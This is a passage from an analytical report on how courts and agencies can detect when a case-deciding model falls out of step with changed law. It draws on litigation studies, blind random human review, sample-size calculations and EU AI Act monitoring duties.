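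The dataset also includes only decisions in which a majority of the Supreme Court explicitly said it was overruling a precedent. Zhang and colleagues left out cases that the court had only limited or distinguished, so that the right answers would be clear. *Alice* built on *Mayo* and changed outcomes without explicitly overruling an earlier case. A system that perfectly identified explicit overrulings could therefore have missed that change, and it would also miss lower courts gradually narrowing a doctrine.

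## How parties react to new law, and what that does to the data

Many lawyers will recognise what a new decision changes, even if a court's system does not detect it. They redraft claims, add facts, cite the new case and settle suits they would once have fought. These reactions change the system's inputs, so covariate shift often follows concept drift. An out-of-distribution detector can pick up this shift without any human rulings, which is the best argument for using one to watch for changes in law.

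### What lawyers change

*Alice* gave patent applicants an obvious reason to redraft their applications. An inventor who had claimed a way of settling payments on an ordinary computer could add technical detail about how the computer did it. A drift detector might pick up the new wording, but Toole and Pairolero studied only applications that predate the decision, so their results can't show how strong this signal was.

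Better evidence comes from US federal courts, where the Supreme Court made it harder to start a lawsuit. After a plaintiff files a complaint, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it before discovery, when the two sides must exchange evidence. Under *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), a judge could dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts would entitle the plaintiff to relief. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) required a "plausible" claim instead. *Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes?* (2015) explains that *Twombly* dropped the *Conley* standard at least for one type of antitrust suit, and that *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the new standard to all civil actions.

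*Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, cites a survey of plaintiffs' lawyers who had filed employment discrimination cases since *Twombly* (2007). Seventy percent had changed how they structured their complaints, and 94 percent of that group now included more facts. A detector trained on complaints from before 2007 might well flag the new ones as unusual.

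Citations are an even simpler signal. Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, quotes two law professors who thought it would be malpractice for a defence lawyer not to move to dismiss with liberal citations to Twombly and Iqbal. A program that counts citations to decisions missing from the training data would flag such motions almost at once. It would also identify the decision staff need to read, whereas a distance score shows only that a filing is unusual.

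### Late, false and missing alarms

These signals come too late for the first people the new law affects. Almost all the first applicants rejected under Alice, for instance, had filed before the decision. Plaintiffs can sometimes amend a complaint, and Cecil and colleagues found that 38 percent of rulings on motions to dismiss dealt with an already amended complaint in 2006, rising to 48 percent in 2010. But lawyers need time to work out what a new standard requires. Appeal courts reversed a number of the early dismissals under Twombly and Iqbal, so the lawyers who first adapted their complaints to those decisions may have misjudged what they required.

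Filings also change for reasons other than new law. Between the nine-month periods ending in June 2006 and June 2010, suits over mortgages and similar financial instruments rose from 1,524 to 4,790 in the 23 courts that Cecil and colleagues studied, or from about 3 to 9 percent of the docket. The collapse of the housing market was the main cause, but the increase coincided with Twombly and Iqbal, so staff who saw an input alarm in those years could easily have blamed those decisions instead.

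The signal may be missing where people have no lawyer or haven't heard about the change. A claimant who fills in a standard benefits form will probably give the same answers whatever the rule is. We can learn little about these people from research on lawyers' reactions. Cecil and colleagues excluded suits with unrepresented parties, partly because judges must read such complaints more generously and so apply a different standard. They also suspected that unrepresented parties' filings were more often scanned images, which their text search would miss. A court's detector could miss these filings too, and these litigants are the least able to notice that a model has applied the old law.

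### Why close cases go to judgment

Parties' reactions also affect the rulings, and therefore the drift alarms that depend on those rulings. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out the model behind this argument. The model works as follows for a negligence claim.

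1. Place every dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins any case at or beyond it.
2. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of their own dispute with some error. From that estimate, each works out the probability that the plaintiff would win.
3. The parties go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

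P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake.

4. Differences this large are common near the standard and rare far from it, so the tried cases cluster around the standard.
5. If the parties predict well, about half of that cluster lies on each side, and plaintiffs win about half of the trials.
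6. When the standard moves, the cluster moves with it, and the win rate returns to about half.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides together $30,000 more than settling. They go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. A plaintiff who thinks the dispute lies exactly at the standard estimates that chance at 50 percent. A defendant who places the dispute one standard deviation lower estimates it at 16 percent, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If both sides instead place the dispute two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, they disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates fall to about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

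### A changed rule with a flat win rate

A simplified example shows how this can affect a court's statistics. Suppose 1,000 disputes arise each year, spread evenly over a scale of carelessness from 0 to 100. The legal standard is 50, and the plaintiff wins if the score is above it. The parties settle or drop every dispute more than 5 points from the standard and take the others to judgment. A higher court then raises the standard to 54, which reverses the correct outcome of 40 disputes a year.

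| | Old standard | Pending cases under the new standard | After the parties adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the cases that reach judgment | 45–55 | 45–55 | 49–59 |
| Plaintiffs' wins, all judgments | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Plaintiffs' wins, scores 49–55 only | 50 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The win rate falls sharply while the court works through cases that the parties chose to litigate when the old standard applied, and then it recovers completely. Comparing win rates from well before and well after the decision would therefore show no change. The change is easiest to detect from the overall win rate just after the decision, before the parties have adjusted.

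Rulings on similar facts still show the change. Plaintiffs with scores from 49 to 55 used to win 83 percent of their cases and now win 17 percent. A model that had learned the old standard perfectly would get 40 of the 100 judgments wrong in each later period, so an alarm based on its errors would still work. The average score of the litigated cases rises from 50 to 54, which an input detector might pick up.

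A larger change would be harder to interpret. If the new standard were 61, the litigated cases would have scores from 56 to 66, and none would resemble the old ones. An input detector would easily detect the change, but Oda's two-model system would have to label the two periods "incomparable".

### How far real win rates recover

The win rate stays flat in this example only if both sides know the new standard, predict results accurately, have equal amounts at stake, and settle whenever a settlement would leave both better off. Disputes must also be about equally common on each side of the standard, although this matters less as the parties' predictions improve. If the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, as a doctor worried about reputation might, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than 50 percent of the time.

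Priest and Klein thought American parties nearly met these conditions. Only about 1 percent of cases went to trial, so they inferred that 99 percent settled. But judges decide many cases on motions without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds. In other countries the rate is often 20 percent or less. Parties therefore disagree about the likely result more often than Priest and Klein assumed, and win rates should recover only partly after a change in law.

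Klerman and Lee know of only one article that tests whether selection is strong enough to keep win rates flat. In that article, Siegelman and Donohue expected employment discrimination suits to be weaker during recessions, because people who lose a job then struggle to find another and are more likely to sue. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, so settlements had not cancelled out the drop in case quality. This is indirect evidence about new law, because the legal standard stayed the same.

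The evidence is stronger that cases that reach judgment differ from those that settle, but the direction of the difference varies. When experts reviewed medical malpractice files, 10 percent of claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one, so the stronger claims tended to settle. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, the weaker cases tended to settle. When judges unexpectedly began to send settled cases to juries, the juries convicted 37 percent of those defendants, compared with 82 percent of defendants whose cases had not settled. A court that sees only litigated cases therefore can't assume that the missing ones were stronger or weaker.

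Selection by settlement matters less for an agency that must decide every application it receives. People affect that agency's data mainly by choosing whether to apply, withdraw or appeal.

### Motions to dismiss after Twombly and Iqbal

The pleading decisions illustrate these difficulties. Many observers expected judges to dismiss more complaints after them. Cecil and colleagues compared 2006 with 2010 in 23 district courts that handled 51 percent of federal civil cases. They chose 2006 because lawyers could not yet be reacting to Twombly, and 2010 because appeals courts had given some guidance by then.

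Defendants reacted to the new standard by moving to dismiss more often. The share of cases with a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim in the first 90 days rose from 4.0 to 6.2 percent. In civil rights cases, where critics were especially worried about the new standard, the share rose only from 9.7 to 10.1 percent. That increase was not statistically significant, and a monitor that counted motions would have detected little change in those cases.

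Judges granted 65.9 percent of the motions at least in part in 2006 and 75.0 percent in 2010. Going by the published counts, excluding the mortgage cases cuts that rise by about half, to 66.3 and 71.0 percent. Most of the overall increase was in dismissals that let the plaintiff amend the complaint. After adjusting for the court, the type of case and whether the complaint had already been amended, Cecil and colleagues found a significant increase in grants only in the mortgage cases. They attribute it to the housing market, since judges often dismissed these suits for reasons unrelated to Twombly, such as missed time limits.

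That explanation is plausible but hard to test. Judges granted 8 of 17 such motions in 2006 and 216 of 235 in 2010. A change in the mix of case types cannot explain a rise within one type, so either the mortgage suits became easier to dismiss or judges became stricter with them. The 17 rulings from 2006 are too few to compare similar suits across the two years.

*Update on Resolution of Rule 12(b)(6) Motions Granted with Leave to Amend* (2011), a follow-up by the same team, traced what happened when judges had allowed an amendment. According to Gelbach, it showed that defendants ultimately prevailed on 56.4 percent of motions in the earlier period and 62.7 percent in the later one. These figures are not adjusted for the type of case.

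Hoffman (2011), in *Twombly and Iqbal's Measure*, disputes that the Federal Judicial Center's results show *Twombly* and *Iqbal* had no effect, and stresses the Center's finding that plaintiffs became twice as likely to face a motion to dismiss. That doubling, from 2.9 to 5.8 percent, is the adjusted estimate for injury and other tort cases in a baseline group of three courts. The adjusted increases were smaller for most other types of case. In employment discrimination, for example, the rate rose from 7.7 to 10.1 percent.

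### The same grant rate under a stricter standard

Gelbach objects, more basically, that the grant rate can't show whether judges became stricter, because the change in law also affects which cases reach them. Defendants file motions they would not have filed before, plaintiffs drop cases they expect to lose, and some cases settle that would not have before, while others no longer settle. The motions filed before and after the change therefore involve a different mix of cases.

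| Cases | Motions granted under Conley | Motions granted under Twombly and Iqbal |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant files a motion under either standard | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Plaintiff sues only under the old standard | 5 of 10 | No suit |
| Defendant files a motion only under the new standard | No motion | 7 of 30 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 35 of 70 |

Judges change their answer in 8 of the 40 cases in the top row (20 percent), but the overall grant rate is 50 percent in both periods. If they had granted only 3 of the 30 new motions, the overall rate would have fallen to 44 percent despite the stricter standard.

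Gelbach proposes counting instead the plaintiffs who lose a motion under the new standard but would previously have reached discovery or received a settlement. In the example there are 15 of them, the 8 in the top row and the 7 with new motions, which is 21 percent of the 70 cases. Nobody can identify them in real data, because each case has only one outcome. But if the parties act rationally, their share is at least

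(motions granted after − motions granted before) / motions filed after

which gives (35 − 25) / 70, or 14 percent. The result is too low because the five successful motions that vanished with the dropped suits reduce the difference.

Applied to the Federal Judicial Center's data, this method suggests that the new standard harmed at least 15.4 percent of the plaintiffs who faced a motion in employment discrimination cases, 18.1 percent in civil rights cases and 21.5 percent in most other cases. Gelbach left out the mortgage suits. The calculation also depends on a stable number of underlying disputes, since an unrelated increase would produce more motions and more grants. The filing data give some support for this, because the number of cases in the 23 courts, excluding mortgage suits, grew by only about 0.5 percent. But disputes could have increased more than filings did if more potential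 plaintiffs decided not to sue.

These percentages do not measure concept drift. If defendants had started filing motions that judges would have granted even under the old law, plaintiffs would have lost more cases even with P(Y|X) unchanged. Gelbach accepts that the available data can't isolate the change in judges' behaviour.

Hubbard is more sceptical in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*. He cites his earlier study, which produced "a fairly precise estimate of zero" for Twombly's effect on dismissals. That study had no data on Iqbal, which extended the standard to all civil suits, so it does not directly contradict Gelbach. Hubbard also points out that motions to dismiss are rare, so Gelbach's lower bound amounts to only about 1 percent of all cases.

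Both descriptions can be right. In the later period, 9.0 percent of employment discrimination cases had an early motion, and 15.4 percent of those cases is 1.4 percent of all employment discrimination cases. The true share may be higher, because the calculation gives a minimum and the study did not count motions after the first 90 days.

### When a court chooses its own cases

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all the cases it hears, which adds another layer of selection. Kastellec and Lax simulated how this affects estimates of which facts matter to the justices. They copied 1,261 appeal decisions on police searches ten times to make a large pool, gave each fact a known weight, and drew outcomes according to those weights. A simulated court then took about 300 cases from the pool, roughly 60 percent at random and the rest by a particular strategy. Kastellec and Lax estimated the weights from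 those cases alone, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each strategy.

In the full pool, the court was about 40 percentage points less likely to uphold a search if police had searched a home. The typical estimate of this difference ranged from a fall of 49 points to a rise of 3.5, depending on how the court chose its cases. The worst distortions came from "anomalous" cases, in which the recorded facts pointed strongly one way but the outcome went the other. A court might take such cases to address issues that existing doctrine does not cover.

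When the court selected close cases, as in Priest and Klein's theory, predictions based on those cases were wrong for about 18 percent of the cases it had not heard. The error rate was 19 percent when the court chose entirely at random and 53 percent when it chose anomalous cases with liberal outcomes. Always guessing that the court would uphold the search would have been wrong only 25 percent of the time. The close cases still overstated the share of liberal outcomes by about 11 percentage points.

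The simulations cannot show which strategy the real court uses to select cases, and it probably mixes several. But they do show that comparing two periods to detect a changed rule is reliable only if the method of selection stayed the same. Kastellec and Lax argue that a new precedent would probably change that method, because the justices may look for different cases to develop the new doctrine and litigants may appeal different ones.

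A trial court could have the same problem if people ruled only on appeals or on cases that a detector flagged. A new flagging threshold could then look like a new rule. Having people rule on a random sample of filed cases would avoid this, but the sample would still leave out suits that people had stopped filing.

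## Obtaining human rulings to check against, and routing cases after an alarm

As a model takes over more of a docket, the court gets fewer of the human rulings it needs to check that model. In the hypothetical court, people decide only the 500 cases a year that the detector flags, and the model decides the other 9,500. An alarm based on human rulings would have only those 500 rulings and any rulings on appeal to use.

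### Why usable rulings run short

The model's own rulings can't show that a rule has changed, because they follow the old one. An alarm such as DDM would record an error rate of zero if it used them as the correct answers.

The model's rulings hide the change in the law from anyone who reads the archive. Before the higher court reverses the rule on issue F, the model grants 342 of the 400 F cases and people grant 20. Afterwards, people deny all 20 of theirs, but the model still grants 342. The recorded grant rate falls only from 90.5 to 85.5 percent, while the correct rate falls from 100 percent to zero. If staff retrained the model on this archive without separating its rulings from the human ones, it would learn to keep granting F claims.

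Some training methods deliberately reuse a model's answers as labels. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes self-training, in which a model adds its own most confident predictions to its training data, and co-training, in which two models supply labels for each other. Both methods save labelling costs while the rule is stable. During a change, the two models in co-training are likely to give each other wrong labels with high confidence, according to the survey.

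Appeals produce human rulings on cases the model decided, but the rulings come late and cover only the cases that parties choose to appeal. How many mistakes appeals catch also depends on the direction of the legal change. After the reversal on F, the model's new mistakes are wrongly granted claims. If an agency runs the model and there is no opposing party, the winners have no reason to appeal and nobody else can. A reversal in the other direction would cause wrong denials, which people can appeal, but many won't know that the law now favours them.

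The flagged cases are unusual by design, so the model's performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on the rest. Suppose it gets 20 percent of flagged cases and 4.4 percent of the others wrong, for an overall error rate of 5.2 percent. If F cases look ordinary, the reversal raises the error rate among flagged cases only from 20 to about 23 percent.

### Rulings that arrive late

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a compact notation for late and missing outcomes. Let oᵢ be the time at which the outcome of case i becomes known, with oᵢ = ∞ if it never does. The cases available at time t for checking or retraining the model are

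S_t = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t}

In the invented court, oᵢ is infinite for 95 percent of cases unless someone appeals.

In *Change with Delayed Labeling*, Žliobaitė (2010) asked when a change can be detected even though labels arrive late. The 2021 survey adapts the answer into a table of four cases, based on whether P(X) and P(Y|X) change. It calls a change in P(Y|X) alone "important & unobservable", which agrees with the earlier proof.

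In Oda's experiment, delaying the labels delayed the alarm by the same number of cases, and other experiments had similar results. In the survey's example, an artificial stream with three abrupt changes, labels that came 10,000 cases late delayed ADWIN's alarms by about 10,000 cases. The model also spent longer after each change with accuracy below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing.

In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, Alencar, Cassales and colleagues tested 16 detectors on seven kinds of artificial stream, each with four abrupt changes. On two of the streams, with labels up to 10,000 cases late, ADWIN typically signalled about 10,032 cases after the changes, and nearly all of that delay came from waiting for labels. STUDD needs no labels. It trains a second model to imitate the first and signals when the imitation gets worse, but on five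 of the seven streams it typically found none of the changes.

A delay in labels does further damage if the model keeps learning. *DT-GOL* (2026) uses the term "blind adaptation zone" for the period between a change and the first labels that reflect it. In its example, the change comes at case 5,000 and labels arrive 500 cases late, so every label that arrives before case 5,500 follows the old pattern. If a court's rulings took a year, its model would train on the old law for that year. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that methods for adapting to drift generally assume labels arrive without delay.

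### Sending routine cases to people at random

The court can create the rulings it lacks by sending a random share of all cases to people, however ordinary those cases look.

1. When a case arrives, a random draw gives it a 5 percent chance of joining the sample.
2. A judge or official decides each sampled case without seeing the model's answer. This ruling is the one that binds the parties.
3. The model answers the case as well, and staff store its answer with the ruling, the legal ground and the name of the person who decided.
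4. Staff count the disagreements, both overall and by issue.

A 5 percent draw selects about 500 of the court's 10,000 cases a year. The detector would have flagged about 25 of them anyway, so the court has to make about 475 extra human decisions.

Staff can combine the random sample with the flagged cases if they weight each reviewed case by its chance of review, π:

estimated model errors = sum of 1/πᵢ over the reviewed cases that the model got wrong

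People review every flagged case, so each mistake found there counts once. They review one in 20 of the other cases, so each mistake found there counts 20 times. If the model gets 100 of the 500 flagged cases wrong and 21 of the 475 other cases reviewed, the estimate is 100 + 21 × 20 = 520 errors, or 5.2 percent of the 10,000 cases on the docket. Pooling the reviewed cases without weighting them would give 121 errors in 975, or 12.4 percent.

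Reviewers must not see the model's answer because they may defer to it. If seeing it led them to drop half of their disagreements, the model's apparent error rate on F after the reversal would be 45 percent instead of 90, and the chance that two reviewed F cases both show a disagreement would fall from 81 to 20 percent.

The court can also have people handle the sampled cases first, which can produce rulings within weeks even if ordinary judgments take a year. After an important judgment, it can get answers even faster by giving judges some closed files on the issue, with the results removed, and asking how they would rule today. Because the facts are unchanged, a consistent change in the answers across several judges would be good evidence of a new rule.

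Random review works only once the reviewers apply the new law. Patent examiners largely ignored the new test for design patents, and reviewers who similarly ignore a change in the law will agree with an outdated model.

### How many cases to review

The reversal on F raises the model's overall error rate from 5.2 to 8.4 percent. A standard formula gives the number of reviewed cases needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁:

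n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.842 gives the test a power of 80 percent. The court therefore needs about 350 cases. It would expect about 18 model errors among them under the old rule and 29 under the new one, and would raise the alarm at 26.

At 500 reviews a year, collecting 350 takes more than eight months. By then, the reversal would have caused wrong results for about 200 people whose cases nobody reviewed.

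DDM needed 922 rulings for the same change. The single test looks better because it assumes that all 350 cases come after the change, that the court tests only once, and that the court knows the old error rate exactly. If the court had to estimate the old rate from an equally large sample, it would need about 760 cases from each period.

Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of reviews needed. If reviewers decide one case in ten wrongly, independently of the model, the rate of disagreement rises only from 14.2 to 16.7 percent, and the court needs about 1,200 reviews. The court could reduce this noise by having a second person check each disagreement, again without being told which answer came from the model.

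As with DDM, tracking F separately detects the change much sooner, because the error rate on F cases rises from 10 to 90 percent. If the court raises an alarm when two reviewed F cases are both wrong, the false-alarm rate is 0.1² = 1 percent and the power is 0.9² = 81 percent. A 5 percent sample takes about five weeks to include two F cases, and by then the reversal has affected about 30 people whose cases were not reviewed.

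But the court does not know in advance that F is the issue to watch. If it runs the same test on 200 issues, it should expect two false alarms per round even when no rule has changed. The table compares alternatives, using the same error rates of 10 and 90 percent for every issue.

| Cases reviewed per issue | Alarm if | Reviews per round | False alarms per round | Chance of detecting a reversal |
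|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both are wrong | 400 | 2.0 | 81% |
| 3 | All are wrong | 600 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 4 | At least 3 are wrong | 800 | 0.7 | 95% |
| 5 | At least 4 are wrong | 1,000 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 2, then 3 more if both are wrong | At least 2 of the extra 3 are wrong | About 406 | 0.06 | 79% |

The two-stage version in the last row is the best trade-off. It takes hardly more reviewing than two cases per issue, gives a false alarm about once in 18 rounds, and has almost the same power.

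A random draw would supply these cases unevenly. With 200 equally common issues, each would arise about 50 times a year, and a 5 percent sample would contain only two or three cases on each. The court would have to draw a fixed number at random within each issue, which requires correct issue labels. The two cases should also go to different judges, so that one judge's reading of the law can't cause the alarm.

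Smaller changes take more reviewed cases to detect. If a new multi-factor test raised the model's error rate on one issue from 10 to 30 percent, the court would need to review 20 to 25 cases on that issue to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

### Monitoring the sources of law

Testing every issue in every round is wasteful when most rules have not changed. The court can use published law to choose which issues to test. If new legislation and judgments point to 10 issues, running the simple two-case test on only those 10 gives one false alarm every ten rounds instead of two every round.

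Official databases make amendments easy to monitor. EUR-Lex, the database of EU law, shows that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated July 8, 2026 and was published on July 24. The regulation's title lists the three earlier regulations it amends, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* marks amended passages, so a reader can see that only one of the article's four paragraphs has changed.

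Staff should take such dates from the official text. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives May 29 as the date the Parliament and the Council adopted the same regulation.

A register of amendments would also flag a lot of harmless rewording, as in the Thai benchmark. This matters little here, because each unnecessary flag prompts only a few reviews and doesn't send every case on the issue to a human.

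Each way of monitoring covers different forms of legal change.

| Signal | Changes it can reveal | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Register of amendments | Amendments, repeals and their starting dates | Overruled precedents, new judicial tests, gradual refinement, and agency guidance unless staff add it |
| Appellate rulings | Overruled precedents and new judicial tests | Amendments and guidance that nobody has yet litigated |
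| Red flags in case law | Precedents that courts are narrowing or abandoning | Amendments, guidance, and a reversal without earlier signs until the court announces it |
| Patterns in judges' reasoning | Slow changes in how judges connect legal provisions | Sudden changes, until many new opinions exist, and decisions without written reasons |
| Random human review | Any change that reviewers apply, whatever its source | Changes on issues too rare for the sample, and new law that reviewers ignore |

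### Red flags

Berman and Hafner wrote in 1995 about systems that predict case outcomes from precedents. Bench-Capon's *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner* recounts that most such systems treated precedents as an unordered set, although the order in which courts decide cases affects the resulting doctrine. Berman and Hafner proposed five "red flags" to warn users that the law might be about to change. *Accommodating Change*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, considers how a system's maintainers could detect each one.

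1. A court explicitly overrules a precedent. This is easy to notice if someone reads the new decisions.
2. A court overrules a precedent without saying so. Staff can run each new decision through the system and investigate when its answer differs from the court's.
3. A court rejects the reasoning behind a precedent in a case with very different facts. Courts might, for instance, change how they decide which state should hear a dispute about a car accident, and the same reasoning might later apply to contracts. The people who maintain a contract system may not be following accident cases.
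4. Courts keep distinguishing a precedent in situations where one would expect it to apply. No single decision reveals this, so someone has to notice a pattern across many.
5. Courts in several areas of law begin to give one purpose more weight than another. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues think that attempts to identify this flag might be difficult and unreliable.

Explicit overrulings are the easiest flags to detect, but they cover only part of the problem. Britain's House of Lords gained the power to overrule its own decisions in 1966 and used it fewer than 20 times in the next 40 years, while hearing 80 or 90 cases a year. Most doctrine changes in other ways. When the US Supreme Court first allowed police to search cars without a warrant, in 1925, it did not discuss privacy. By 1976, the idea that people expect less privacy in a car was established doctrine. A monitor that checked only for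 explicit overrulings would have missed this change.

The check for the second flag uses appellate decisions as test cases, and it will sometimes wrongly suggest that the law has changed. A model with a 5.2 percent error rate would disagree with about five of every 100 new decisions even if the law were stable. The actual number would probably be higher because appeals tend to involve harder questions.

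Berman and Hafner also gave an algorithm for scoring how far red flags have weakened a precedent. The algorithm doesn't include a way to identify the flags, and Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues report that researchers have made little use of it in empirical work. It is therefore better as a checklist for a lawyer who follows the field than as an automatic alarm.

### Changes in the reasoning of opinions

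Judges' written reasons may change even when the statute doesn't. In *Three Decades of Doctrinal Evolution in U.S. Bankruptcy Law*, Huang measured such a change by counting how often judges cited pairs of sections of the US Bankruptcy Code in the same opinion. The study covered about 6,500 opinions on Chapter 11, the part of the code that companies use to reorganise. Some sections concern how the company operates, such as those on selling assets and obtaining new loans, while others determine how much each creditor receives.

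From 1982 to 2005, judges mostly dealt with asset sales and loans separately from paying creditors. Between 2006 and 2017, they cited the sections on these two subjects together more often. An algorithm that groups sections by their citation links moved the sections on asset sales and loans into the group about paying creditors. The code itself had remained largely stable, so a register of amendments would have shown little of this change.

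Huang attributes the new pattern to the deals that companies and creditors brought to court, which increasingly settled both subjects at once. The citations may therefore reflect covariate shift as much as a new rule. The study also compares 12-year periods, which are far too long for an alarm. A court could compare shorter periods, but it would have fewer opinions in each. Routine decisions often come with no detailed reasons, and if a model drafted them, its citations would keep following the old pattern.

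### Finding the affected issue

A drift alarm applies to a group of cases and does not identify which ones are affected, unlike an out-of-distribution detector, which picks out individual cases. Someone has to identify the affected cases before the court can respond.

A good first step is to read the cases where the model and the human rulings disagree. Among 350 randomly reviewed cases, about 14 raise issue F. After the reversal, the model gets about 13 of these wrong, along with about 17 of the other 336. A lawyer who sorted these roughly 30 disagreements by legal ground would find that nearly half concerned issue F, whereas only one or two did before the reversal. Recent judgments and amendments on that issue would then help explain the increase.

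The court should next send every F case to a human, even when the case looks ordinary or the model is confident. This adds about 30 human decisions a month. If the court lowered the detector's threshold instead, and F cases look like any others, it would have to review half the docket, or 5,000 cases a year, to catch half of the F cases.

Defining the issue too broadly at first is safer than defining it too narrowly. If the court's search finds only 90 percent of F cases, the model continues to decide 40 a year and gets about 36 of them wrong. If the search also picks up 400 unrelated cases, the result is 400 unnecessary reviews. Staff can narrow the definition as rulings come in. Where the old rule still governs some pending cases, they should also record which version of the rule applied to each case.

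The court must also review the F cases that the model has decided since the new rule took effect, because the model applied the old rule to them. Many of the people affected will not know that they have grounds to complain. Staff can find these cases only if they kept a record of which ones the model decided and when.

Sometimes the alarm comes from a single surprising judgment that later courts may ignore. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues recommend leaving the system's rules unchanged at first and marking every prediction that relies on the doubtful precedent. In earlier research they describe, such a judgment is called a "Black Swan" and the later cases that reinforce it "Gray Cygnets". Marking is enough when a lawyer reads each prediction. If a model decides cases alone, the court should send the marked cases to people until later rulings settle whether the precedent will be followed.

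### Returning cases to the model

Many drift methods retrain the model as soon as an alarm sounds. The 2021 survey gives two reasons to notify people instead. A model trained on the few cases since the change may be unstable, and unreviewed automatic updates can treat underrepresented groups unfairly. Both concerns apply strongly to a court. The survey suggests preparing a new model in the background and deploying it only after a person approves it.

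Retraining is also worthwhile only if the rule has changed. Oda compared several responses to an alarm on artificial data. When one logical rule replaced another, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent. When a numerical threshold moved, it raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.7 percent. When only the inputs changed, retraining on 2,000 labelled cases raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. In the invented court, collecting 2,000 labels through random review would take four years.

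After a clean reversal like the one on F, the court may not need to retrain the model, because a lawyer can write an instruction to deny every F claim. The hard part is then identifying F cases reliably. If the new test is vague, a simple instruction won't be enough, and the model needs examples of how judges apply the test.

Before the court hands the issue back, it should test the updated model on human rulings that were not used to train it. If the model gets 29 such cases right in a row, the court can be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate on the issue is below 10 percent, because a model with a 10 percent error rate would do this less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). F cases arrive at about 33 a month, so the test takes about a month once the model is ready. However, a model with an error rate of only 2 percent would fail the test 44 percent of the time, so the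 court might prefer a larger sample with a few mistakes allowed.

Twenty-nine rulings by one judge would be weaker evidence than this calculation implies, for the same reasons that apply to clustered votes. If judges still disagree about the new rule, no model can match all of them, and the court should have people handle the issue for longer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes monitoring duties on high-risk systems. High-risk uses in its Annex III include helping judges research and apply the law and helping public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

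Article 26 covers deployers, meaning organisations that use a system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think the system may present a risk as the Act defines it
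- keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

Article 72 covers providers, who develop a system or have it developed. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template for these plans. An agency that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so it would have both sets of duties.

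Neither article mentions concept drift or requires human rulings made independently of the model. Meeting the duty on input data would not reveal a changed rule, because the filings on issue F are as representative after the reversal as before. The general duty to monitor could include random blind review, but only if the provider's instructions call for it or the court chooses to do so. The Commission's template would be a natural place to ask for such a check.

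Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a human ruling or an appeal takes a year, a court that kept logs only for the six-month minimum would have deleted the model's answers before it could compare them with the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* argues more generally that drift research offers many ways to detect a change but does not address whether the remaining evidence is good enough to support decisions about the system. A suitable period for a court is at least the time its slowest rulings take plus the time it needs to find and reopen affected cases.

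Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case. It does not require a court to publish how often its model disagrees with human judges, so a litigant may be unable to find out whether anyone has checked the model against current law. The legal experiments described so far do not provide this information either, because they used archives, invented amendments or benchmark questions rather than monitoring a model that was deciding live cases.
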